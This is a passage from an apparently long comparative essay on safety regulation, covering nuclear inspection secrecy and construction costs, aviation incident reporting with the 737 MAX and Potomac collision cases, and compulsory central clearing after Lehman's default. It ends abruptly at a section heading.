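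After Three Mile Island, European regulators began to require filters on the vents that relieve pressure in a containment building, but American and Japanese regulators did not. Similar filters had reduced the harm at Windscale. According to Physics Today's *The past and future of nuclear regulation*, unfiltered gas from three of Fukushima's containments contaminated so much land that about 100,000 people had to relocate. NRC staff later estimated that filtered vents would cost $15 million to $20 million per reactor.

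### Should the grades be secret?

Critics object that the people who live near a plant cannot see its grade, although they would suffer most from an accident. The industry also funds INPO, and industry chief executives sit on its board. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued for INPO reports held by the NRC, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold documents INPO had supplied voluntarily.

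The Union of Concerned Scientists offered indirect evidence that insiders overlook problems. At a group of plants it monitored, workers, NRC inspectors and equipment failures had all revealed faults, but the plants' internal auditors had found none. Those auditors worked for the plants, so their conflict of interest was more obvious than that of an inspector from another company.

INPO replies, in its chapter for the NRC, that staff speak frankly only if they trust inspectors to keep what they hear private and use it constructively. It also accepts a duty to ensure that the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules. The NRC publishes its own inspection findings, so the public still gets some information.

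This defence is reasonable as long as INPO's inspections supplement public ones, but weaker if they replace them. Camacho reports that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has justified plans for fewer NRC inspections partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Much of the best evidence for that culture is in reports the public cannot read. INPO's argument is also a better reason to keep staff interviews confidential than to keep the grades confidential. NEIL now receives the full reports and can raise a plant's premiums because of them, yet plant staff still talk to the inspectors.

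## Nuclear construction costs and the loosening of reactor rules, 1970–2026

The NRC's plans for fewer inspections are part of a wider loosening of American reactor rules since 2024. Supporters argue that safety regulation made reactors unaffordable in the 1970s and left the country burning coal instead. Construction costs did rise enormously, partly because rules changed during construction. But utilities were cancelling reactors years before Three Mile Island, and costs varied widely among plants built under the same rules.

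### The case against the regulators

The most persuasive version of the argument is that a new rule costs more once construction has begun. If the rule requires two sets of cables to be further apart, a designer can move them on a drawing for very little. Once workers have installed the cables, they have to tear them out and reinstall them, while the utility pays interest on a plant that earns nothing.

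Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, report that interest made up about 35% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and 65% for those begun a decade later. A plant that cost $1 billion before interest would therefore have cost about $1.5 billion in total if begun in the mid-1960s and $2.9 billion if begun a decade later. High interest rates in the 1970s and longer construction both contributed to the difference.

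Reactors that were under construction during the Three Mile Island accident and opened later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke attributes the cost difference to physical rework and redesign because the figures exclude interest.

Devanney argues in *Where did the turnkey contracts go* that changing rules made fixed-price turnkey contracts impossible, because the Atomic Energy Commission could alter the requirements after a manufacturer had signed. That is plausible for the 1970s, but manufacturers had already given up turnkey contracts in 1966 because they were losing money on them.

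Another part of the argument is that a rule preventing rare reactor accidents can cause more deaths than it prevents if it leads a utility to burn coal instead, because air pollution from coal plants kills people even in normal operation. In 1984 the US Office of Technology Assessment found in *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* that utilities planned to complete 43 gigawatts of coal plants between 1988 and 1991 but only 11 gigawatts of nuclear, much of which it expected them to cancel.

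### Cancelled before Three Mile Island

*A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) reports that utilities had made 40% of their reactor cancellations before the accident. Utilities later cancelled or indefinitely deferred all 13 reactors they had ordered after 1975.

Electricity demand grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972, a rate that doubles demand in ten years, and most utilities assumed this growth would continue. From 1973 to 1982 demand grew by 2.6% a year, which adds only about 29% in ten years. Utilities had ordered far more plants of every kind than they needed, and they cancelled fewer than half as many coal plants as nuclear plants.

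Utilities preferred to keep their planned coal plants because those were quicker to build and their costs had risen less. Between plants completed in 1971 and those due in the 1980s, the cost of a nuclear plant rose more than fivefold after inflation, while the cost of a coal plant roughly tripled. Nuclear regulation cannot explain the increase for coal, so it probably does not explain all of the increase for reactors.

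The Three Mile Island accident therefore did not start the decline. Regulation may still have contributed, because regulators were tightening the rules well before 1979.

### Where the money went

Koomey and Hultman (2007), in *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005*, compiled the busbar cost (the cost of electricity as it leaves the plant) for each of 99 American reactors. They argued that anyone forecasting costs far from the historical median should justify the difference.

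Eash-Gates and colleagues studied construction costs, excluding interest, for 107 plants and found that the cost of a new plant more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Engineers usually expect costs to fall as builders learn from repetition. The group also examined the four most common standard designs separately and found that costs rose in all four, and that in three the first plant was the cheapest.

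To find out why costs rose, researchers divided the cost of one Westinghouse design into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72% of the increase. The government database that supplied the figures lists the causes as a growing number of safety rules, rework as designs changed, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. This supports the critics, but the list doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

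The group then tried to measure the causes for one part of the plant, the containment building, whose direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff and procedures interfering with work on site, and another 30% to research and development, mainly a new design with much thicker steel. They attributed the remaining 40% or so to a decline in on-site performance that no rule had directly required.

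The 30% figure applies to the containment building, which accounted for only 3–4% of plant costs in 1976 and 1987, so it does not mean that regulation caused 30% of the rise in the cost of a whole plant. It also leaves out safety improvements that the group counted as research. The thicker steel was part of a design that cools the containment by natural air flow, without relying on operators. Constant rule changes may also have been partly responsible for the poor morale.

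The evidence of poor site management is stronger. In interviews, skilled workers at nuclear sites said they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, and they blamed 27% of the lost time on missing materials and tools. The amount of steel and concrete installed per hour of labour fell five to six times faster at nuclear sites than in construction generally.

Differences between plants also suggest that regulation alone does not explain high costs. Cohen (1990), in *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants*, blamed "regulatory turbulence" for high labour costs. In 1987 these were $1,520 per kilowatt at a typical plant but only $660 at the best plants, which had the same federal regulator. Field supervision cost almost five times as much at the typical plant as at the best ones. St. Lucie 2 in Florida was under construction during the Three Mile Island accident, yet its owner finished it in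 six years for about $3,100 per kilowatt, excluding interest. Other plants under construction at the time of the accident cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt, according to AEI's *Can America build nuclear again*.

### Strict rules, late rules and one-off designs

Three explanations fit the American cost record because they all apply to the same years. Rules became stricter, new rules often came after builders had fixed the design, and utilities kept ordering plants that differed from one another. Comparing the United States with France and South Korea helps to separate these causes.

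France had stable rules and a single customer, the state utility EDF, which also managed construction. EDF ordered reactors in large batches and saved design changes for the next batch. Its chief executive, Marcel Boiteux, recalled that when an engineer had a good idea, the answer was to "put it on file". *An assessment of the costs of the French nuclear PWR program 1970–2000* (Grubler, 2009) gives the results by series.

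| French series | Size (megawatts) | Number built | Average construction time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 900 | 6 | 63 |
| CP1 | 900 | 18 | 65 |
| CP2 | 900 | 10 | 67 |
| P4 | 1,300 | 8 | 78 |
| P'4 | 1,300 | 12 | 90 |
| N4 | 1,500 | 4 | 126 |

In France, construction times barely changed across 34 reactors of similar design, then lengthened as EDF moved to larger units and replaced American designs with French ones. Construction averaged 76 months across the whole programme, compared with 108 in the United States.

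Researchers dispute how much French costs rose. Grubler had only EDF's total spending for each year, so he divided it among the reactors then under construction and estimated that the last ones cost 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the first. In 2012 the national audit office published actual costs. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used these in *Revisiting the Costs Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power* (2015) and found that the last reactors cost only 1.5 times as much as the first. Koomey and colleagues objected that the auditors had left out €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs. That omission would understate the cost of every French reactor, but it would understate the increase only if later reactors had more than their share of the missing costs.

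*Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) uses engineering costs obtained from EDF. French costs rose 2.4 times between reactors completed at Tricastin in 1980 and at Chooz in 2000. In the same study, American costs rose almost fourteenfold from Turkey Point 3 in 1972 to Shoreham in 1989. Shoreham is an extreme case, and a dispute over evacuation plans stopped it from operating commercially. Even so, France clearly avoided the worst of the American increase.

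France had both stable rules and standard designs, so its total costs cannot show which mattered more. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel learned more by comparing individual projects in France and the United States. They found that plants were built faster, and therefore more cheaply, when a country was building fewer designs at once. Experience reduced costs only when the same engineering firm built the same model again. That may explain why repeating a design did not reduce costs in the United States, where several firms managed construction.

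Stricter safety requirements also raised construction costs somewhat in France. Grubler thought they were probably a small cause compared with the larger units and the switch to French designs. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that reactors with better safety records had cost more to build, though safety records do not directly measure the cost of safety equipment.

The drawback of French stability was that the government that wanted the reactors built also controlled the people who checked them. France set up an independent nuclear regulator only in 2006, after EDF had finished all 58 reactors, according to Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*. The advantage also did not last. EDF planned to build a new design at Flamanville for €3.3 billion, but the auditors later put the cost at up to €19.1 billion including finance, according to Enerdata's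 *Flamanville-3 nuclear project's cost may rise by €6.7bn (France)*.

South Korea is the main example of falling costs. It began by importing large reactors already developed in other countries, and one utility designs, builds and runs all its reactors. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus studied 349 reactors in seven countries and concluded that nuclear power has no built-in tendency to become more expensive, according to the Breakthrough Institute's summary, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*.

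Koomey and colleagues replied that South Korea was the only one of the seven where costs had fallen in the modern era, and that the utility had supplied its figures without an independent audit. They also objected that leaving out interest hid the cost of delay. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues (2017) thought the study's treatment of costs was too narrow to support its conclusions. The study does show that the American increase was not inevitable, but South Korea is weak evidence that reactors can keep getting cheaper. In 2012 and 2013 the country had to shut several reactors after discovering forged quality certificates for their parts.

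On this evidence, late rules and one-off designs explain more of the increase in American construction costs than the strictness of the rules alone. Many rules came late because utilities had ordered reactors before regulators settled important safety questions. The Atomic Energy Commission issued dozens of construction permits while it was still unclear how emergency cooling should work, and utilities then paid to change half-built plants as those questions were resolved. France and South Korea started with designs on which American companies had already done much of the expensive learning.

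### Faster licensing since 2024

The United States had a remedy for late rules long before the current reforms. Since 1989 the NRC has been able to approve a standard design in advance and issue a single licence to build and operate a plant. Between 2012 and 2018 it licensed 14 large reactors this way. Utilities have completed two of them, both at Vogtle in Georgia. They opened in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than double the original estimate of $14 billion. Crews there and at an abandoned project in South Carolina placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed.

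Reformers reply that a slow and expensive review keeps new companies out. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it had spent about $500 million preparing its first design for approval, and the NRC did not certify it until January 2023, six years after the company applied. That cost and delay are a serious barrier for a firm with no income from reactors. But even with the design approved, a group of Utah utilities cancelled NuScale's first project that November, after the expected price of its electricity had risen from $58 to $89 a megawatt-hour.

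Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with large majorities from both parties, and President Biden signed it in July 2024. It cut the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for reviews and set a 25-month timetable for reviewing some proven designs at existing nuclear sites. It also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

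President Trump went much further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. He gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on any new reactor and told it to finish a wholesale revision of its rules by November 2026. He also called for staff cuts and asked the agency to reconsider its assumption that even very small radiation doses carry some risk. He ordered that the safeguards committee, which Congress had made permanent in 1957, be cut to the minimum the law allows. The stated aim was to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050.

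The new licensing rule, Part 53, began with a 2019 law. Most existing rules assume that water cools the reactor, so a company with a different design has to argue for exemptions. Under the version the NRC proposed in October 2024, applicants analyse what could go wrong in their own design and show that it meets general safety goals. This suits unusual reactors better, but it relies more on calculated probabilities, and a new design has little operating experience to check them against.

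NRC reviews have become faster. The agency approved a larger version of NuScale's reactor in May 2025, and that July it cleared the way for the closed Palisades plant in Michigan to restart. In December 2025 its staff finished their safety review of TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, about 20 months after the company applied, and found no safety reason to refuse a construction permit. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the staff had rushed and that the design lacks a conventional containment building. TerraPower relies instead on several barriers meant to hold radioactive material, and on coolant that is not under high pressure.

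A deadline can make a review more efficient by getting staff to spend less time on minor questions. It can also lead them to postpone major ones until after construction starts, which would recreate the problem of late rules. The result depends partly on whether staff feel free to refuse an application when time runs out. In June 2025 the president dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner and former NRC chair, who said he was given no cause. An earlier order had required independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review.

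The Energy Department is also authorising some test reactors itself, without an NRC licence, and in August 2025 it chose 11 projects for a pilot programme. Test reactors could supply the operating experience that designers lacked in the 1960s. But the department's job is to promote nuclear power, and it also regulates the safety of these reactors. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission to separate those two roles.

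## Incident reporting and its failures in aviation, 1974–2026

For decades, airlines learned about safety mainly from crashes. As crashes became rarer, airlines had fewer to learn from, so from the 1970s the industry also collected reports of mistakes and near misses that had hurt nobody. Airlines have far more operating experience to draw on than companies seeking faster licences for new reactors, which have little to show a regulator.

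Arnold Barnett, who studies airline risk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates that a passenger's chance of dying on a flight fell from about one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. But the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 and a collision near Washington in 2025 all followed warnings that had reached people with the power to act on them.

### A mountain another airline knew about

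On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was flying through cloud toward Dulles airport, near Washington. The crew descended to 1,800 feet, the minimum altitude for a later part of the approach, and the plane hit a mountain 25 nautical miles short of the airport. All 92 people on board died. The NTSB's *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia, December 1, 1974* (1975) lists the crew's decision to descend as the probable cause. The approach chart showed the altitude limits poorly, and the crew misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed.

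NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) describes how a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach six weeks earlier. The crew reported the incident through an anonymous programme that United had recently started. United warned its own pilots, and the FAA also learned of the incident, but there was no established way to warn other airlines.

According to US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*, TWA and the US Air Force had both told the FAA that pilots could misinterpret the phrase "cleared for the approach". A national reporting system might have passed United's warning to TWA's pilots, but it would not have made the FAA change the phrase.

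### Why NASA holds the reports

The FAA announced a national reporting programme in the spring of 1975. It could also fine pilots and suspend their licences, so pilots who reported their own mistakes to it risked punishment. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from AOPA, an association of private pilots and aircraft owners, quotes the agency as recognising that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. The FAA therefore asked the space agency NASA, which does aviation research but has no power over pilots, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the FAA paid for, began work in April 1976.

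Anyone can file a report, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants and mechanics. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also removes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) records no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

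The immunity is narrower than its reputation. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule if it learns of the incident from another source, but it will not impose a fine or a suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years; and
- the person sent NASA a report within 10 days.

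A pilot who drifts off the assigned altitude by mistake and reports it within a week normally keeps their licence, even if a controller noticed. This protection does not cover deliberate deviations. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. Air traffic controllers get immunity from a separate programme.

According to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, the system received 1,464 reports in its first quarter and sent out 130 alerts, or one for every 11 reports. NASA now receives more than 10,000 reports a month. It has collected over 2.3 million in total and issued about 8,150 alerts, or one for every 280 reports. Analysts therefore have far more reports to search through for each alert, but this does not mean the system has got worse, because many reports describe problems they already know about. NASA sends its alerts to organisations that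 can fix the problem, but it cannot require them to act.

Nobody can say how many crashes ASRS has prevented. The reports are voluntary, so a rise in their number may mean more danger or more willingness to report. Railways and hospitals have borrowed the model, and proposals for AI incident reporting often cite it.

### Teaching crews to speak up

William Reynard, who directed ASRS from 1980 to 1996, observed that human error stood out more as aircraft and equipment became safer (Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*). Human error contributed to the deadliest aviation accident, which happened in ASRS's first year. On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s, from KLM and Pan Am, collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people.

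The KLM captain, one of the airline's most senior instructors, began his takeoff without clearance while the Pan Am aircraft was still on the runway. Two radio messages that might have stopped him blocked each other. When his flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was clear of the runway, the captain said it was, and the engineer did not challenge him.

In December 1978 a United DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was dealing with a landing gear problem, and ten people died. Other crew members had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough. NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1979, and United introduced the first full training programme in 1981. The method, which became known as crew resource management, teaches captains to ask for others' views, and junior crew to state a concern plainly and repeat it if the captain ignores it. Crews practise on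 complete simulated flights, dividing the work while something goes wrong. The FAA made the training compulsory for airlines in the 1990s.

Studies found that trained crews communicated better in simulators and on real flights. The psychologist Robert Helmreich, who led much of this research, warned that accident rates could not be used to judge whether the training worked, because accidents were too rare and programmes too varied. The best-known case in the training's favour is that of a United DC-10 that lost all its hydraulic controls over Iowa in 1989. The crew, helped by an instructor travelling as a passenger, steered by varying the engines' thrust, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing. The captain gave the training much of the credit.

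### An 80% target

Two American airliner crashes in 1996 killed 340 people. A White House commission then called for a fivefold cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. The FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to reduce the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% over the same period.

CAST's analysts reviewed past accidents and listed measures that could have interrupted each one. They scored each measure on how much risk it would remove and how practical it was. For example, if flying into the ground accounts for 30% of the risk and a warning device would prevent 90% of those crashes, fitting it to half the fleet would remove 13.5% of the total risk. CAST chose the measures that scored highest, and its members committed to carrying them out. Several of the first measures dealt with crashes like TWA 514. The Flight Safety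 Foundation traces terrain warning systems, among other changes, to that accident.

By 2008 the risk had fallen by 83%. Some of this drop would have happened without CAST, since the FAA had separately ordered airlines to install better terrain warnings. The starting point also included 1996, an unusually bad year. But the improvement lasted. After a commuter airliner crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people, no US passenger airline had another crash with more than one death until January 2025.

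That left CAST with few new accidents to analyse, so it turned to precursors. The FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme pools flight recorder data and safety reports from airlines after a contractor removes the names. It had 42 member organisations in 2012 and more than 250 in 2024.

ICAO counted 95 accidents worldwide in 2024 among more than 37 million scheduled departures, or 2.56 per million. IATA, the airlines' association, reports a lower rate for the same year, 1.13 per million flights, largely because it leaves out events such as turbulence that injure people without damaging the aircraft. Ten of the accidents ICAO counted were fatal, killing 296 people. More people died in 2025, mainly because an Air India Boeing 787 crashed at Ahmedabad in June and killed 260 people.

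### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 first flew in 1967. For the MAX version, Boeing fitted larger engines further forward on the wing, which made the nose rise too easily in some manoeuvres. To correct this, Boeing added flight control software called MCAS, which turned the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two vanes that measured the angle at which air met it, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that vane wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and if the pilots corrected this, MCAS pushed it down again a few seconds later.

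The first version of MCAS needed two types of signal to act and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. After test flights, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, required only one type of signal and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

Boeing's safety analysis rated a false activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. The ban on single failures that can destroy an aircraft, and the limit of one failure in a billion flight hours, apply only to failures that the manufacturer rates as catastrophic, so this assumption made a single sensor acceptable. Congressional investigators later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

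Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA relied on them to report problems. Such delegation is decades old, and the FAA has never had enough specialists to check every part of an airliner itself. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. FAA engineers did not fully understand how much MCAS had changed. In a company survey that year, 39% of the Boeing employees who did this work and responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

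On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, the crew switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. They reported some of the warnings, but not that the tail had moved by itself or how they had stopped it. The aircraft crashed the next morning with a different crew, killing 189 people.

The FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to switch off the motor. In December its analysts estimated that without a permanent fix the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or about one every three years. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another sensor failure and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after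 most other countries had done so.

An estimate of one crash every three years may have made a wait of a few months look tolerable, but the second crash came about three months later. The calculation assumed a fleet of thousands when only a few hundred were flying, so the analysts had probably greatly underestimated the risk. The FAA had certified the design, and grounding it would have meant admitting a serious mistake.

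The MAX returned to service in late 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and act only once. That December, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose such systems and the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. The FAA had also taken over issuing the airworthiness certificate for each new MAX, but in September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of them again.

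### Fifteen thousand close encounters

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional airliner collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. Airliners landing on runway 33 crossed above this route. A helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the correct descent path, and the gap would be smaller if the helicopter flew further out over the water.

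The system depended on helicopter pilots seeing airliners and keeping clear, a method that had failed over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The helicopter crew told the controller twice that they had the airliner in sight, but nothing on their cockpit recording suggests they knew they were about to hit it. About 17 seconds before the collision, the controller told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked the instruction, much as overlapping messages had blocked each other at Tenerife. Since 1994 the FAA has had a standard for equipment that prevents this, but only one manufacturer has had a design approved.

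The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives the number of close encounters between helicopters and commercial airliners near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, when there were 944,179 airline arrivals and departures. The first row includes the encounters in the second and third.

| Distance apart sideways | Distance apart vertically | Encounters | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
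| Under 1 nautical mile | Under 400 feet | 15,214 | 1 in 62 flights |
| Under 600 feet | Under 400 feet | 210 | 1 in 4,500 flights |
| Under 1,500 feet | Under 200 feet | 85 | 1 in 11,100 flights |

Most of the 15,214 close encounters were probably routine, because the rules let aircraft fly close together when a pilot has agreed to keep clear by eye. The 85 closest encounters, about two a month, are harder to dismiss as routine. Helicopters also often flew above the altitude limit. On the stretch of Route 4 that included the collision site, 260 of 523 flights in 13 months did so at least once.

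### Why the warnings prompted no action

Pilots had also reported the danger. In less than five years, they filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport through their airlines' programmes. But these made up about one in 190 of the 16,116 reports about the airport. In April 2024 a pilot reported to ASRS passing about 300 feet above a helicopter without any warning from controllers, and suggested better separation.

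No organisation outside the FAA could see the whole pattern. The airline, PSA, had its own pilots' reports but no access to the radar data. The Army did not take part in ASIAS and did not collect flight data from its helicopters for safety purposes. Its near-miss database had no entries for the Washington area. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off an airliner's collision alarm, and one changed its procedures after finding out.

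The FAA had most of the data but reviewed it in ways that hid the risk. Its software flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told Congress that staff checked them mainly for rule violations and classed none as a near collision (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

Another measure misleadingly made Washington look safer than average. Near the airport, airliners' collision alarms issued instructions to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. But the equipment does not issue these instructions below 900 feet, to avoid false alarms during landing. Route 4 was well below that height, so the count missed the most dangerous encounters. The milder alert works lower down, but about half the airliners using the airport were not set up to record it.

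After a near collision in 2013 at almost the same place, a group of controllers at the airport proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled getting no explanation of why their managers had not adopted it. They also asked the FAA to mark dangerous spots on the helicopter chart. The agency refused, saying that "hotspots" were for aircraft on the ground. FAA rules required a yearly review of the chart, but the agency could not produce any record of one.

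Some staff were afraid to complain. One safety specialist would not talk to investigators until she had retired, and described being harassed for objecting to unsafe practices. Controllers in the same organisation had said they were comfortable using its confidential reporting programme. They trusted it to protect them, but managers did not have to act on the reports it collected.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins its statement of probable cause with the FAA's placement of the route and the agency's failure to review the data or act on recommendations. It also attributes the collision to the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the controllers' workload, and the Army's failure to warn pilots about errors in their altimeters. Homendy told reporters in March 2025 that the FAA could have used the data "any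 time", according to FlightGlobal.

The important data are easier to find after a crash. An analyst in 2023 would have seen thousands of encounters at one airport and no collision, along with worrying figures at other busy airports. But anyone could have recognised this danger without statistics by comparing the helicopter chart with the approach to runway 33 and working out the 75-foot vertical separation.

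### Collecting warnings and having to act on them

The FAA's rules for long flights by twin-engine aircraft made better use of precursors, because airlines could lose permission for such flights if the rate of engine shutdowns exceeded a set limit. Nobody had set a comparable limit for encounters between helicopters and airliners. The FAA had not defined what counted as too close for this purpose, so it had no threshold at which it would have to close the route.

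Automatic limits can discourage reporting when they depend on people reporting themselves. If ten reports of close calls would close a route, anyone who wants it open has a reason not to file the tenth. Limits work better with measurements that nobody has to volunteer, such as radar positions. Confidential reports are more useful for explaining why close calls happen.

The NTSB made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. One is for an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of them, which would let outsiders put pressure on the agency but would not oblige it to act. A stronger one is for the FAA to change its design rules so that every helicopter route has vertical separation from airport approach paths. Route 4 would have violated that rule, and nobody would have had to count near misses to show it. But the FAA can refuse recommendations. The NTSB had urged it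 to require equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft, and in November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA wrote that it would not pursue further requirements. In the NTSB's simulation, such equipment would have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact, instead of about 20.

### Stopping every departure

Air traffic control deals much better with a sudden, obvious failure. The FAA halted departures across the United States because of a technical problem at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern Time on 13 November 2026, according to its *Nationwide Ground Stop*. The fault affected communications at the regional centres that handle high-altitude traffic. Sources told CBS News that an update to the network had caused it to reboot and crash.

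Aircraft on the ground stayed there, and those already flying continued to their destinations, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Is There a Nationwide Ground Stop Today?* (2026). Controllers had fewer aircraft to handle as flights landed and none took off. The FAA accounted for every flight. The stop lasted more than four hours, and by 8 p.m. airlines had cancelled about 5,000 flights and delayed more than 10,000, according to WKNO's *FAA lifts the nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (2026). It was the second nationwide stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The first, in January 2023, came after contractors accidentally deleted files and a system that sends safety notices to pilots failed.

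This fallback works because an aircraft parked at an airport is safe. A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, and a clearing house's contracts keep changing in value after it closes its market. The fallback also works because FAA staff on duty have the authority to stop traffic before they know the cause of a problem. According to The Ritz Herald's *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop After Communications Failure* (2026), they gave the order about 18 minutes after the trouble began. The FAA removed that stretch of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025, about twelve years after a near collision first led controllers to request the change.

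## Central clearing made compulsory, 2008–2026

Unlike airlines and reactor builders, which grew through customer demand, clearing houses grew after 2009 largely because governments required traders to use them. Governments could therefore strengthen clearing houses before sending them more business, and they partly did. International standards came out before most of the legal requirements to clear, but most rules for rescuing a failing clearing house came years later.

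### Lehman's swaps

The case for compulsory clearing rested heavily on one success, LCH.Clearnet's handling of the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008. The investment bank held $9 trillion of interest rate swaps at LCH.Clearnet, the London successor to the company that had set Hong Kong's margins in 1987.

In an interest rate swap, one side pays a fixed rate on an agreed sum and the other pays a variable rate. The sum, called the notional value, never changes hands. On a $100 million swap with a fixed rate of 4%, if the variable rate is 5%, the side paying the variable rate owes the other $1 million a year. Lehman's $9 trillion was therefore far more than it could lose, but a small change in interest rates could still have cost the clearing house a great deal.

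LCH.Clearnet declared Lehman in default at 9:15 am on Monday 15 September. According to de Terán (2008), six traders from other member banks had begun hedging the swaps by 9:40. They made new trades that would roughly offset any gain or loss on Lehman's positions when interest rates changed. After this hedging, the clearing house auctioned five portfolios, one for each currency, between 24 September and 3 October (LCH.Clearnet, *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully resolved*, 2008).

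When they joined, banks had agreed to lend the clearing house traders in a default, take part in the auctions, and accept any unsold trades it assigned to them. They had rehearsed the procedure but never used it. LCH.Clearnet's *SwapClear* (2009), a presentation to the European Central Bank, puts the cost of Lehman's default at 35% of the bank's initial margin, which left the default fund untouched.

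The rest of Lehman's business was harder to handle. Some clients' futures were mixed up with the bank's own, and Lehman's administrators at first supplied coded printouts when the clearing house needed digital records. The clearing house's head of risk told de Terán that this delayed its work by about 36 hours. It could withstand the delay because it held spare margin from Lehman's trades in other markets.

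The Chicago Mercantile Exchange did less well in the same week. Varma points out in *Lehman and the Derivative Exchanges* that the exchange had to pay the winning dealer about one and a half times the collateral available for Lehman's interest rate positions. Spare collateral from Lehman's other positions prevented what might have been a large loss. Governments rescued several other big financial firms that autumn, so neither clearing house had to cope with a series of failures.

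### The G20 decision

Politicians had a contrasting example in the insurer AIG, which had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage securities through private contracts, with no clearing house collecting margin. When the banks demanded collateral, AIG could not pay, and on 16 September 2008 the US government rescued it with an $85 billion loan.

A year later in Pittsburgh, the G20 leaders agreed that all standardised private derivatives should be cleared through central counterparties by the end of 2012. Uncleared contracts would carry higher capital requirements, which made clearing attractive even where the law did not require it.

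Large banks were already clearing many of their swaps by choice. LCH.Clearnet had opened its swap service in 1999 and handled about half of the interbank market when Lehman failed. But only about a quarter of all privately negotiated interest rate contracts went through clearing houses in 2009, compared with almost two thirds by 2018.

### Surviving the largest one or two members

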